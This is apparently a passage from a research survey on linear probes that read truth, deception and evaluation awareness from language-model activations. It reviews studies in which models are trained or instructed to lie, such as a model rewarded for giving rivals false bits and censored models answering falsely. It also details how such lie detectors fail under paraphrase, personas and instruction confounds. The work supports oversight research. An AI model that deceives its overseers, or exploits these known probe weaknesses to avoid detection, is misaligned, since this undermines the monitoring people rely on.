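Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found a much steeper drop with a frozen probe. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two variants of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, an "honest" one on correct answers and a "dishonest" one on plausible wrong answers. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added component called an adapter. Zolfaghari then averaged each variant's activations over all tokens and trained linear probes to distinguish the honest variant from the dishonest one.

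The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on TruthfulQA, and between 0.91 and 1.00 when applied unchanged to MMLU questions. Zolfaghari then paraphrased held-out TruthfulQA questions by replacing words, restructuring sentences, or translating the text into another language and back, with 106 questions for each method. The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. With so few questions, sampling error is roughly 0.04 to 0.06, so most of these scores are hard to distinguish from chance.

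Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the training questions were phrased. But a direction that depended so heavily on phrasing should also have failed on MMLU, where the questions are entirely different.

The direction may instead have reflected which adapter was in use. As a control, Zolfaghari trained two more adapters on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward. In four of the five models, the honesty probe also reached 1.00 within the first three layers. The best probes on the models before fine-tuning scored only 0.72 to 0.84.

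Zolfaghari argues that the two signals are largely separate because the average cosine between their directions is below 0.05. This is weak evidence, because each pair of adapters would produce its own distinctive pattern, and two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

A probe that recognises adapters should still work on paraphrases if the same adapters process them. Zolfaghari notes that the adapters in the paraphrase test may have had different settings, because the original computing environment was lost. If the probe came from the old adapters and the paraphrases passed through new ones, it would have failed on the original wording too. This would also explain why the three kinds of paraphrase gave results within 0.02 of each other in each model. Running the 106 questions in their original wording through the adapters used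 for the paraphrases would show whether the adapters, rather than the wording, caused the failure.

Ordinary truth probes compare true and false claims inside a single model, so they cannot rely on differences between adapters. The drop to near chance may therefore not apply to them. The study measured only ranking, so it doesn't show how far the score for any one question moved.

### A statement and its opposite

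Rewording can also reverse a claim, and the readout should then be 1 minus the original. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested this pair by pair in 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues' method for finding a true/false direction without labels.

Each pair has a safe statement and a harmful one, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and the claim that women are too emotional to lead. In some pairs, one statement negates the other with "not", while in others the two are worded independently. The probe therefore separates harmful claims from safe ones, so the results may not hold for factual truth.

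The researchers add "Yes" or "No" to each statement, which gives four readouts per pair. Let s₊ and s₋ be the readouts for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h₊ and h₋ those for the harmful one. They compute two scores:

Contradiction Index = s₊·h₊ + s₋·h₋

Polar Consistency = ½ · [(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] · sign(s₊ − h₊) · sign(h₋ − s₋)

The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Polar Consistency is close to 0 when the probe accepts one statement as strongly as it rejects the other, and negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements. For example, readouts of s₊ = 0.92, s₋ = 0.08, h₊ = 0.11 and h₋ = 0.89 give a Contradiction Index of 0.17 and a Polar Consistency of 0.001. If all four readouts were 0.5, the probe would be useless and the Contradiction Index would be 0.5, but Polar Consistency would still be a perfect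 0.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, only 28% of layers reached an accuracy of 0.75 or more. At those layers, the median scores were 0.055 for Polar Consistency and 0.41 for the Contradiction Index. If the readouts in a pair were perfectly symmetric, an index of 0.41 would correspond to about 0.71 for one statement and 0.29 for the other, which is a fairly weak opposition.

As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed average Polar Consistency by 0.27 and the Contradiction Index by 0.32. The scores differed much less, by 0.03 and 0.07, between the set containing only negations and the set that also included independently worded pairs. The probes therefore respond to the meaning of "not", not just to the presence of an extra word.

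This study comes closest, of the rewording studies described so far, to measuring the shift in score for one claim, because it compares readouts within each pair. But Sadiekh and colleagues report averages and medians and train new probes for each set of statements, so their figures don't show how far a frozen probe's score for a particular claim would move.

### Hindi mixed with English

Many people in South Asia mix Hindi and English within a sentence, a style called Hinglish. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested whether probes trained on one language still work on such text. Three models answered questions in Hindi, English and Hinglish, and each question came with a passage containing the answer. Singh made the Hinglish versions by replacing about 40% of the content words in 2,242 Hindi items with English words from a dictionary.

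An answer counts as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer, measured by token-level F1, is at least 0.5. The table compares frozen probes trained on English or Hindi with probes trained and tested on Hinglish, at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer. The layer that worked best for the training language is in brackets.

| Model | Trained on | Prompt: frozen probe | Prompt: Hinglish probe | Answer: frozen probe | Answer: Hinglish probe |
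|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 0.898 (layer 12) | 0.932 | 0.924 (layer 19) | 0.949 |
| | Hindi | 0.953 (layer 14) | 0.932 | 0.963 (layer 15) | 0.949 |
| Mistral-7B | English | 0.917 (layer 14) | 0.893 | 0.939 (layer 15) | 0.977 |
| | Hindi | 0.939 (layer 2) | 0.893 | 0.991 (layer 19) | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 0.876 (layer 15) | 0.962 | 0.934 (layer 27) | 0.981 |
| | Hindi | 0.943 (layer 14) | 0.962 | 0.964 (layer 16) | 0.981 |

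In 11 of the 12 comparisons, the frozen probe scores less than 0.05 below the Hinglish probe, and in five it scores higher. Frozen probes always score higher at the last answer token than at the end of the prompt, which agrees with Orgad and colleagues' results on free-form replies. The best layer ranges from 2 to 27, but Singh found that AUROC levels off within the first few layers, so small differences probably determine which layer scores highest.

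Hindi-trained probes transfer to Hinglish better than English-trained ones for all three models and at both positions. Singh suggests this is because the Hinglish text keeps the script and grammar of Hindi. The design also helps the Hindi probes, because the Hinglish items are altered copies of the Hindi items those probes were trained on.

Mistral-7B gave only 17 correct answers to the 2,242 Hindi questions, which makes the AUROC unstable. Labeling by word overlap may also have marked correct answers as wrong when they were in a different language or spelling, so the probes may partly detect the form of the answer.

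Singh reports only how well the probe ranks answers, so its readouts could be badly calibrated without the results showing it. Training gave correct and incorrect answers equal weight. A readout of 0.5 therefore means that the activation is equally typical of both, so the chance that the answer is correct is the overall share of correct answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share is 86% in English and 24% in Hinglish, so the same readout would mean a very different chance of being correct in each language, even if the probe separated answers equally well in both. A separate correction for each language could fix this, but it would require labelled answers in both.

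### Natural paraphrases of one claim

Everyday rewordings may do less damage than typos. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) used another language model to write natural paraphrases without adding or omitting details, then drew ten sets, each with one paraphrase of every item. Of the methods compared, the trained probe varied most between sets, but only by about 3 percentage points. By comparison, the frozen medical probes of Mishra and colleagues lost about 0.10 AUROC when the text changed from textbook prose to other styles.

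Such averages can hide large changes in individual claims. If half the readouts rise by 0.2 and the other half fall by 0.2, the average readout stays the same. AUROC may also change little if the shifts affect true and false claims alike. To measure how much the readout for one claim varies with wording, a researcher would have to score many paraphrases of it with the same frozen probe and report the spread.

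There seems to be no published study that does this for a truth probe and natural paraphrases.

The wording of the question about truth can matter as well. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) compares questions that call for True/False, Valid/Invalid or Yes/No answers. The choice made no difference at any layer of Llama-3.1 but changed the results substantially in Gemma-2, mostly in the earlier layers. This test, too, measured performance across claims.

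### Training on varied wordings

One possible explanation for these results is that the probes' training claims varied too little in wording. If every claim has the same form, the training loss doesn't penalize a weight vector w that points partly along directions in which activations change with wording alone. The frozen probe's logit then shifts when the wording changes. If the training set contains several versions of each claim with the same label, such a w fits the data worse, so training reduces the probe's sensitivity to wording.

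There is good evidence that training probes on varied data helps, although it comes from varying datasets and tasks, not paraphrases. For example, Liu and colleagues' probe worked much better on unseen types of task after training on more than 40 datasets than after training on TruthfulQA alone. On other datasets, the TruthfulQA probe was less accurate than asking the model directly (63%). A more flexible classifier did not solve the problem. Fine-tuning the entire model on TruthfulQA gave 80% accuracy on that dataset but 57% on others.

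Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found a similar gain with five question-answering datasets. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least 1 billion parameters.

Varied training is less likely to help with the losses in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. Those probes had already been trained on the altered text, so their lower AUROC suggests that truth was harder to read from the activations. More examples of typos might improve the fit somewhat, but they can't restore information the model no longer represents.

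It also isn't clear whether training a probe on varied wordings makes its readout for a single claim more stable. An experimenter could test this by training one probe on a single wording of each claim and another on several, with the same number of training examples for each probe. Both probes would score paraphrases of claims that neither had seen. The varied wordings would have helped if the second probe's readouts for each claim varied less across paraphrases without all moving closer to 0.5.

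## Instructions to be honest, to deceive or to play a role

Varied wording in the training set can make a probe more stable only if the wording is unrelated to the label. Many lie probes are trained on data that doesn't meet this condition. To collect honest and dishonest text, researchers instruct the model to be honest in half of the prompts and to deceive in the other half. The instruction then predicts the label perfectly, so a classifier that detects only the instruction scores as well in training as one that detects lies.

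Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the usual method for training a probe intended to detect an intention to deceive. The experimenter writes a fact into the model's reply and places it once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The label records which instruction preceded the reply. Because the reply is identical in both cases, its truth cannot help to predict the label. How well the probe detects deception depends on the instructions chosen. With the standard pair of instructions in Gemma-2-9B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on replies the model had written under pressure to lie. A pair that mentioned pressure raised this to 0.697, although Natarajan and colleagues picked that pair after seeing the results.

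### When the truth and the prescribed answer coincide

The same confusion can arise when every training label is a correct truth label. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt (the opening text that sets a model's role and rules) states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. The prescribed answer is the bit this rule requires, even if the model writes something else.

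| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, the labels for "true bit" and "prescribed answer" are identical, so training on either gives the same w and b. Even 100% accuracy on held-out ally trials can't show which of the two the probe detects, because the labels agree there as well. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

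The two readings come apart on rival trials. Whenever a trial whose bit is 1 scores higher than one whose bit is 0, the pair counts as a success for truth and a failure for the prescribed answer, and a tie counts as half a success for each. For any probe trained on ally trials, it follows that on rival trials

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

An AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone for any model, so a truth probe can score far below chance on a deceptive model even if the model's activations still contain the truth.

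Probes trained on affirmative city facts have the same problem with negated ones. The user's role in the game corresponds to the polarity of the city statements, and the remedy is to add rival trials to the training data, much as adding negated statements helps with city facts.

### Recovering the truth by mixing contexts

Jayabahu tested this remedy on a Gemma-2-9B model trained with rewards until it gave rivals a false answer on every trial. The model replied with one of two letters, and the prompt reassigned which letter stood for 0 and which for 1 on each trial, so a probe could not succeed by detecting a fixed letter. The probes read the last token of the prompt.

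At the final layer, truth probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 in all three runs. In four other setups, which included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the ally-only probes scored 0.000 to 0.056 and the probes trained on both scored 1.000.

The mixed probes achieved this recovery with 700 labelled examples, compared with about 350 for the ally-only probes. Roughly half of the 700 were rival trials labelled with the true bit. Jayabahu did not compare the two kinds of training at equal size, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the additional examples. However, more ally trials could not have separated the two labels, because the labels agree on all of them. A developer who has never caught a model deceiving would have no labelled rival trials to add.

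Ally-only probes ranked rival trials correctly in the middle layers, and the ranking reversed only in later layers. In one run, the AUROC fell from 0.354 at layer 26 to 0.008 at layer 27 of 42. Perfect aliasing makes a probe's meaning ambiguous, so the labels alone don't determine whether the ranking reverses. Two other models, a Llama and a Mistral, had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969.

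The main weakness of the recovery result is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe that scores 1.000 may be reading a retained copy of a digit. That is far easier than detecting whether a model's own claim is true. Jayabahu therefore added a version in which the model must compute the bit by comparing two quantities under a rule that varies between prompts. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay makes simple copying unlikely. But this model deceived only 55% of rivals and gave allies the right answer 73% of the time, so the result does not reproduce the main experiment in a harder setting.

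Truth probes are usually trained on prompts that give the model no reason to answer falsely, so the true answer always matches the answer the prompt calls for. A probe trained on these prompts could track either one. If it tracks the answer the prompt calls for, using it to check the model's stated confidence will fail when the prompt calls for a falsehood, because the readout will support the model's confidence in the false answer.

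### Refitting for each instruction

A second experiment in the same paper shows how much of an apparent effect of instructions can come from refitting the probe. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 versions of the instruction about rivals, from a hint to a strict command, and probed the final layer. The experiment compared ally-only probes refitted to each version with a single probe trained on a reference version and applied unchanged to the other 14.

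On rival trials, the refitted probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. The lowest refitted scores suggest that some instructions reverse the model's representation of truth, but the frozen probe never reversed. On the version with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same activations, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. How often the model deceived did not explain the differences, since two versions that produced false answers to rivals on about 80% of trials gave refitted AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080.

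Frozen probes are not always better than refitted ones. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes trained on stated bits to inferred bits, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. The records for the frozen probes are also incomplete, and the reference version was not varied, so a different one might have given a wider range.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, also refitted their probes, which limits what they can conclude. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to judge statements after an honest, neutral or deceptive instruction. They trained a separate probe for each instruction and layer to predict the True/False answer that the instruction called for. The probes did well under all three instructions, with accuracy highest near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that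 the factual information survives a deceptive instruction and that later layers only switch the word the model writes.

The information may well survive, but these accuracies do not show it. Under the deceptive instruction, the label is the opposite of the truth, so a refitted probe can score well either by detecting the truth and reversing the sign of w or by detecting the answer the model is about to write. Training a probe on the honest prompts and applying it to the deceptive prompts without refitting would distinguish these cases. The probe would still rank statements by truth in the first case and would reverse the ranking in the second.

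### Personas that contradict the facts

Role-play can require a model to give false answers to stay in character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with reality. Five are from the real world, such as a flat-earther, five are from fiction, such as a citizen of the Star Trek universe, and five are from history, such as a medieval physician.

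The researchers collected 1,486 yes/no questions that Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B all answered correctly as a helpful assistant and incorrectly as the persona. This gave 8,916 replies, half of them correct. They labelled each reply by whether it matched the answer the model consistently gives as an assistant, so a persona's falsehood counts as a lie even if it sounds sincere.

The researchers scored the replies in two conditions. In the first, each reply follows the system prompt that produced it. The correct replies all come after "You are a helpful assistant" and the incorrect ones after a persona prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the prompt. In the second, the shared-persona condition, both replies follow the persona prompt, so the system prompt no longer predicts honesty. For example, a prompt for a Ptolemaic astronomer precedes both the reply that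 the Earth travels around the Sun and the reply that it doesn't.

The table shows each probe's AUROC in the first condition and then in the shared-persona condition, averaged over the 15 personas. It covers eight earlier probes, one of which von Klinski and colleagues also adapted to chat, and a probe of their own.

| What the probe's training data contrast | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
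|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements without a chat format | 0.628 → 0.607 | 0.840 → 0.823 | 0.625 → 0.626 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 → 0.885 | 0.735 → 0.668 | 0.672 → 0.215 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (logistic regression) | 0.862 → 0.438 | 0.947 → 0.613 | 0.915 → 0.607 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions (principal component analysis) | 0.921 → 0.824 | 0.982 → 0.201 | 0.931 → 0.547 |
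| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to lie | 0.941 → 0.819 | 0.872 → 0.751 | 0.940 → 0.838 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after instructed replies | 0.901 → 0.328 | 0.962 → 0.595 | 1.000 → 0.171 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the same prompt | 0.906 → 0.901 | 0.885 → 0.934 | 0.905 → 0.955 |
| "Yes" and "no" to being a helpful AI | 0.549 → 0.325 | 0.178 → 0.116 | 0.632 → 0.916 |
| "Yes" and "no" to being deceptive | 0.196 → 0.655 | 0.360 → 0.500 | 0.473 → 0.471 |
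| Statements plus conflicting instructions (their own probe) | 0.980 → 0.976 | 0.945 → 0.900 | 0.964 → 0.988 |

On Gemma 4, the probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?" was the best in the first condition and the worst in the second. A developer with only the first results would have chosen it. Both probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions also lost accuracy in all three models. Among the earlier probes, the one with the highest AUROC on shared personas in all three models was trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt, so the prompt could not predict the label.

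In the shared-persona condition, the correct reply comes from a different prompt, so it is unfamiliar text in that position. As a control in Llama, the researchers placed both replies after the assistant's prompt, which made the persona's reply the unfamiliar one. The ten probes' average AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.798, so unfamiliar text alone doesn't explain the losses.

Instructions are not the only source of error, since a probe trained on plain statements in chat form fell to 0.215 on Gemma 4. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that many probes detect whether a reply does what the prompt asks. They tested this with sums where, for example, the prompt requires an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer is in round brackets and a wrong one is in square brackets. On Llama, eight of the nine earlier versions had AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to rate the wrong but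 properly formatted answer as more honest. The ninth scored 0.956, but it had ranked the persona replies backwards in the first condition.

Two further tests separate truth from the likelihood of a reply and from a character's stated private belief. On Llama, every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three, yet its AUROC on shared personas was 0.171. Something these tests don't cover must have caused that low score, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge.

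### Training on instructions that conflict with the facts

They train their own probe on affirmative and negated statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. A third of the training examples are yes/no questions that follow an instruction to answer incorrectly, such as always answering "No" when the truth is "Yes". Both answers appear in the training set, each labelled only by whether it is factually correct. In these examples, the true answer disobeys the instruction, and the model is very unlikely to write it. Including them applies the same idea as adding rival trials.

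The probe reads the marker that ends the model's reply, which is the same token in every example. The researchers measured how much each design choice contributed on Llama.

| Version of the probe | Shared personas | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Plain statements, end-of-reply marker | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements as chat replies, same marker | 0.885 | 0.105 |
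| With conflicting instructions added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the gain on personas came from moving the reading to the next kind of token. The new training examples with conflicting instructions produced the rest, and only they changed the result on the compliance test. They may contribute more in other models. On Gemma 4, the chat version without them scored 0.215 on shared personas, compared with 0.988 for the full probe.

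This probe has the best overall record in the study, averaging 0.976 on Llama's shared personas and at least 0.900 for every model and condition. But its designers also designed the tests, and they expected the near-perfect scores on the three extra tests because they had built the training set to remove the confounds those tests measure. The persona results are more independent, since the training data contain no personas, although a correct reply goes against the prompt in both the training data and the persona tests. Some results were weaker. The AUROC was 0.693 for a British wizard played by Gemma 3, and the earlier probe trained on replies to the same prompt did better on average on that model's shared personas (0.934 compared with 0.900).

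If a persona prompt lowered every readout by the same amount, these AUROCs would not change, but comparing the readouts with stated confidence would give the wrong result for every claim. In their control experiment, von Klinski and colleagues scored the same replies after the assistant's prompt and after the persona's, so such shifts could be measured, but they report only the AUROC for each prompt.

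### Ten pairs of instructions at every layer

If the instruction affects what a probe learns, an experimenter has to choose the instruction and the layer together. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) did this in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* for two Chinese models that often give false answers on politically sensitive topics. They trained probes on true statements that followed either an honest or a deceptive instruction, and tried ten pairs of instructions at every layer.

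| Model | Best layer | Best pair | Honest instruction in that pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 47 | 8 | To provide factual and accurate information |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 20 | 3 | To pretend to be someone who always provides accurate information |

An experimenter could save effort by finding the best layer with one pair of instructions and comparing all the pairs there, but this works only if roughly the same layer is best for every pair. The different winners in the two Qwen models don't test that assumption, because the models also differ in size and training. Better evidence comes from Jayabahu, who trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect a deceptive instruction in four wordings and tested them on a fifth. Each test checked whether the probe's score separated trials on which the model obeyed and answered falsely from trials on which it answered truthfully despite the instruction.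 Two of the five wordings produced enough trials of both kinds for this test.

| Wording left out of training | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Layer 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.325 | 0.477 | 0.781 | 0.652 | 0.607 |
| B | 0.638 | 0.483 | 0.394 | 0.200 | 0.080 |

Someone who chose the layer by testing on wording A would pick layer 24, where the probe for wording B ranks the trials backwards. Someone who tested on wording B would pick layer 8, where the probe for wording A ranks them backwards. The effect of the layer therefore depends on the instruction. The two rows differ in both training and test wording, so they don't show which matters more.

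One likely reason is that early layers carry the vocabulary of an instruction, while later layers carry more of its meaning. Four of the five wordings contain contrasts such as "truth" and "falsehood", but wording B has none. When Jayabahu tested only whether the probes could detect the deceptive instruction, the probe trained on the other four wordings scored 0.404 on wording B at layer 8 and 0.991 at layer 24. Probes tested on two of the remaining wordings scored 1.000 at every layer, so those tests alone would have shown no difference between layers.

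Ordinary validation can go wrong in a similar way. Von Klinski and colleagues usually chose the earliest layer at which a probe reached its best AUROC on held-out training data. For one probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, this was layer 4 of Llama 3.3 70B, presumably because the instruction is already easy to detect there. The researchers then used separate role-play data to select layer 22, where the probe scored 0.862 in the first persona condition, compared with 0.645 at layer 4.

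When a joint search picks the best of several hundred combinations, that combination's score is partly due to chance. Casademunt and colleagues chose their combinations on the same three datasets for which they report AUROCs, so those figures are probably too high. Even so, only the role-play dataset gave clearly useful AUROCs, 0.791 for the larger model and 0.817 for the smaller one. On TruthfulQA and on answers to ten questions about censored topics, the AUROCs were between 0.527 and 0.606.

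They also applied the chosen probes to answers to 90 new questions about censored topics, with each probe's cut-off set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies as deceptive. The probe for the smaller model flagged 69% of the untruthful answers and 3% of the truthful ones. The probe for the larger model flagged 86% of the untruthful answers, but also 43% of the truthful ones. The larger model's probe therefore raised far more false alarms on sensitive topics than on ordinary chat, and the search over layers and instructions did not prevent this.

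## How much of a probe score belongs to the model and how much to the prompt

If a different pair of instructions changes how well a probe works, the probe's score reflects the instructions as well as the model. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Valentin Noël, 2026) estimates how much each contributes. Its probes measure evaluation awareness (whether a model's activations differ between a test and ordinary use), not truth. But like the truth directions of Marks and Tegmark, they are differences of means, and in both cases the researcher has to choose the prompts.

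Noël's score also differs from a readout because it is a single number for a whole model rather than for one claim. Researchers use it to compare models.

### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Noël wrote six introductions that present a prompt as a test and six that present it as ordinary use. One of the test introductions describes a trial in which human supervisors watch for unusual behaviour. The ordinary-use introductions include a private chat, a request from an application, and one step of a longer job for a user. The task that follows is byte-for-byte identical across all twelve.

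For each of six test framings and six deployment framings, Noël averaged the model's activations over all tokens and tasks. Subtracting each deployment average from each test average gave 36 directions. Noël applied each direction to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as testing and half as deployment. A direction's score is the largest distance between its AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. A direction that ranks the prompts backwards therefore counts as a success, because an AUROC of 0.3 scores the same as 0.7.

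The main experiment used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows their scores when Noël contrasted the supervised trial with three deployment framings. The last column gives the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step in a longer job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
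| Request from an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of tests, while one using the third would conclude that they are less aware. Across all 36 pairs of framings, 21 correlations are positive and 15 are negative.

A correlation over four models can easily be noise. To check this, Noël repeatedly split the 400 prompts into halves and computed the slope of score against size on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to 0.874 for all 400 prompts. The slopes are therefore mostly reproducible for these four models, although they might differ for others.

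### Two studies with opposite trends

Noël uses this result to argue that the choice of prompt explains why two papers found opposite trends with model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, left out the Qwen family and reported that scores rise with model size across 15 models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no steady rise in 11 models. The best AUROC went up and down with size in Qwen 2.5 and fell from 0.756 to 0.586 in Gemma 2.

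That explanation is doubtful, because the two studies seem to have used the same contrasting prompts. Both describe a set of 203 prompts from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues' *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). The studies differ more clearly in their models. Noël notes that even where both cover the same model family, they use different generations, so the slopes are not directly comparable. The text around the prompts may also have mattered. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried three chat templates on GPT-OSS-20B, the default gave a much higher score than the other two.

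A comparison within a single model gives better evidence that the contrasting prompts matter. Nguyen and colleagues used different sets of prompts to build six probes for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes' AUROCs on the same test data ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. The weakest probe also read a much later layer than the best ones, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

### How closely the directions agree

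Noël compared the directions themselves in ten models from four families. Directions computed from the same pair of framings on different halves of the tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. The result was similar when Noël read only the last token (0.98 and 0.35), so the number of framing tokens in the average does not fully explain it.

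The 0.37 includes pairs that share one of their two framings. Noël found that 27.3% of the variance in the directions is common to all 36, while 39.9% depends on the test framing and 31.5% on the deployment framing. These percentages imply a cosine of about 0.67 for two directions with the same test framing, 0.59 for two with the same deployment framing, and 0.27 for two that share neither.

More tasks would not bring the directions closer together, because a direction computed from a single task already had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. That cosine is high partly because every task has the same introduction. In the prompts Manek used, where the questions themselves vary, a direction from one question had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction.

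A low cosine between two probes does not prove that they rank prompts differently, as the work on weighted cosines showed for truth probes. The changes in the models' scores are more direct evidence.

### Objects, facets and interactions

Noël used generalizability theory to calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the model. Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972) set out this statistical framework in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. It treats a score as one of many that the researcher could have obtained under equally acceptable conditions. The object of measurement is what the score is meant to describe, which here is the model. Facets are the conditions that the researcher could have chosen differently, such as the wording and the test items.

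The method divides the variance of the scores into components due to, for example, differences between models or between wordings. The interaction between model and wording is large if a wording raises some models' scores and lowers others', in which case changing the wording can change the models' ranking.

*Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment*, by Brennan, includes an example from education that shows why interactions matter. Several people carry out several tasks, and raters score the results. The variance between people is 0.298, but the interaction between people and tasks is larger, at 0.493, because different people do well on different tasks. The raters hardly disagree about who did better. With five tasks and three raters, the reliability of the ranking is 0.73. With ten tasks and one rater, it is 0.82, even though each person needs only ten ratings instead of fifteen.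 Extra tasks help more than extra raters because most of the inconsistency comes from the tasks.

For a probe, the corresponding formula is

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Eρ² is the generalizability coefficient. It estimates how well a ranking of the models would hold up under other wordings and items, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other terms are:

- σ²_m, the variance between the models' average scores over all wordings and items.
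- σ²_mw, the interaction between model and wording. Averaging over k wordings divides it by k.
- σ²_mi, the interaction between model and items. Averaging over n blocks of items divides it by n.
- σ²_res, the remaining variance, including any effect of particular combinations of model, wording and items. Averaging over both facets divides it by kn.

The first coefficient's denominator omits the variance due to wording alone, because a wording that shifts every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. A second coefficient, Φ, includes that variance in the denominator and applies when the level of the score matters.

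### The model's share of the variance

Among the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models account for 0.8% of the total variance in scores. With one wording and one sample of items, Eρ² is 0.018 and Φ is 0.014, so the model ranking from one such study barely predicts the ranking from another with a different wording.

Collecting more test items would barely help. Eρ² rises to only 0.021 with unlimited items and one wording, but to 0.541 with unlimited wordings and the four blocks of items that Noël used. If σ²_m is set to 1, the limit of 0.021 implies that σ²_mw is about 47, since 1/(1 + 47) ≈ 0.021. Noël estimates that σ²_mw is 13.4 times σ²_mi, so σ²_mi is about 3.5. Unlimited items therefore remove only the smaller term. Unlimited wordings remove the larger one and leave 3.5/4, so the coefficient is 1/(1 + 3.5/4) ≈ 0.53, close to Noël's figure.

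The models' rankings show the same problem, and checking them doesn't require estimating variances. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, was 0.066 across the 36 pairs of framings. Its median was 0.740 in simulated designs of the same size with real differences between models.

Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine wordings, taking a coefficient of 0.80 as the standard. This estimate assumes that the models differ as much as their published scores, which span 0.102 for these four models, while their averages over all 36 pairs span only 0.023. The assumption is generous because published scores from a single set of prompts include some of the interaction that the extra wordings are supposed to average out. With the variance between models that Noël measured, the formula gives a coefficient of only about 0.14 for nine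 wordings and four blocks of items. Adding more wordings could not raise it to 0.80, because the limit is 0.541.

The 36 pairs also provide less information than 36 independent wordings would, because they come from only six test framings and six deployment framings. The coefficient for the full design was 0.257 when Noël took this structure into account, and 0.629 when the pairs were treated as independent. Since 0.629 is above the supposed limit of 0.541, that coefficient and the limit must come from different versions of the calculation. The coefficients are best read as rough magnitudes. When Noël kept the two kinds of framing separate, the number needed for a reliable comparison rose from nine pairs to 56 test framings.

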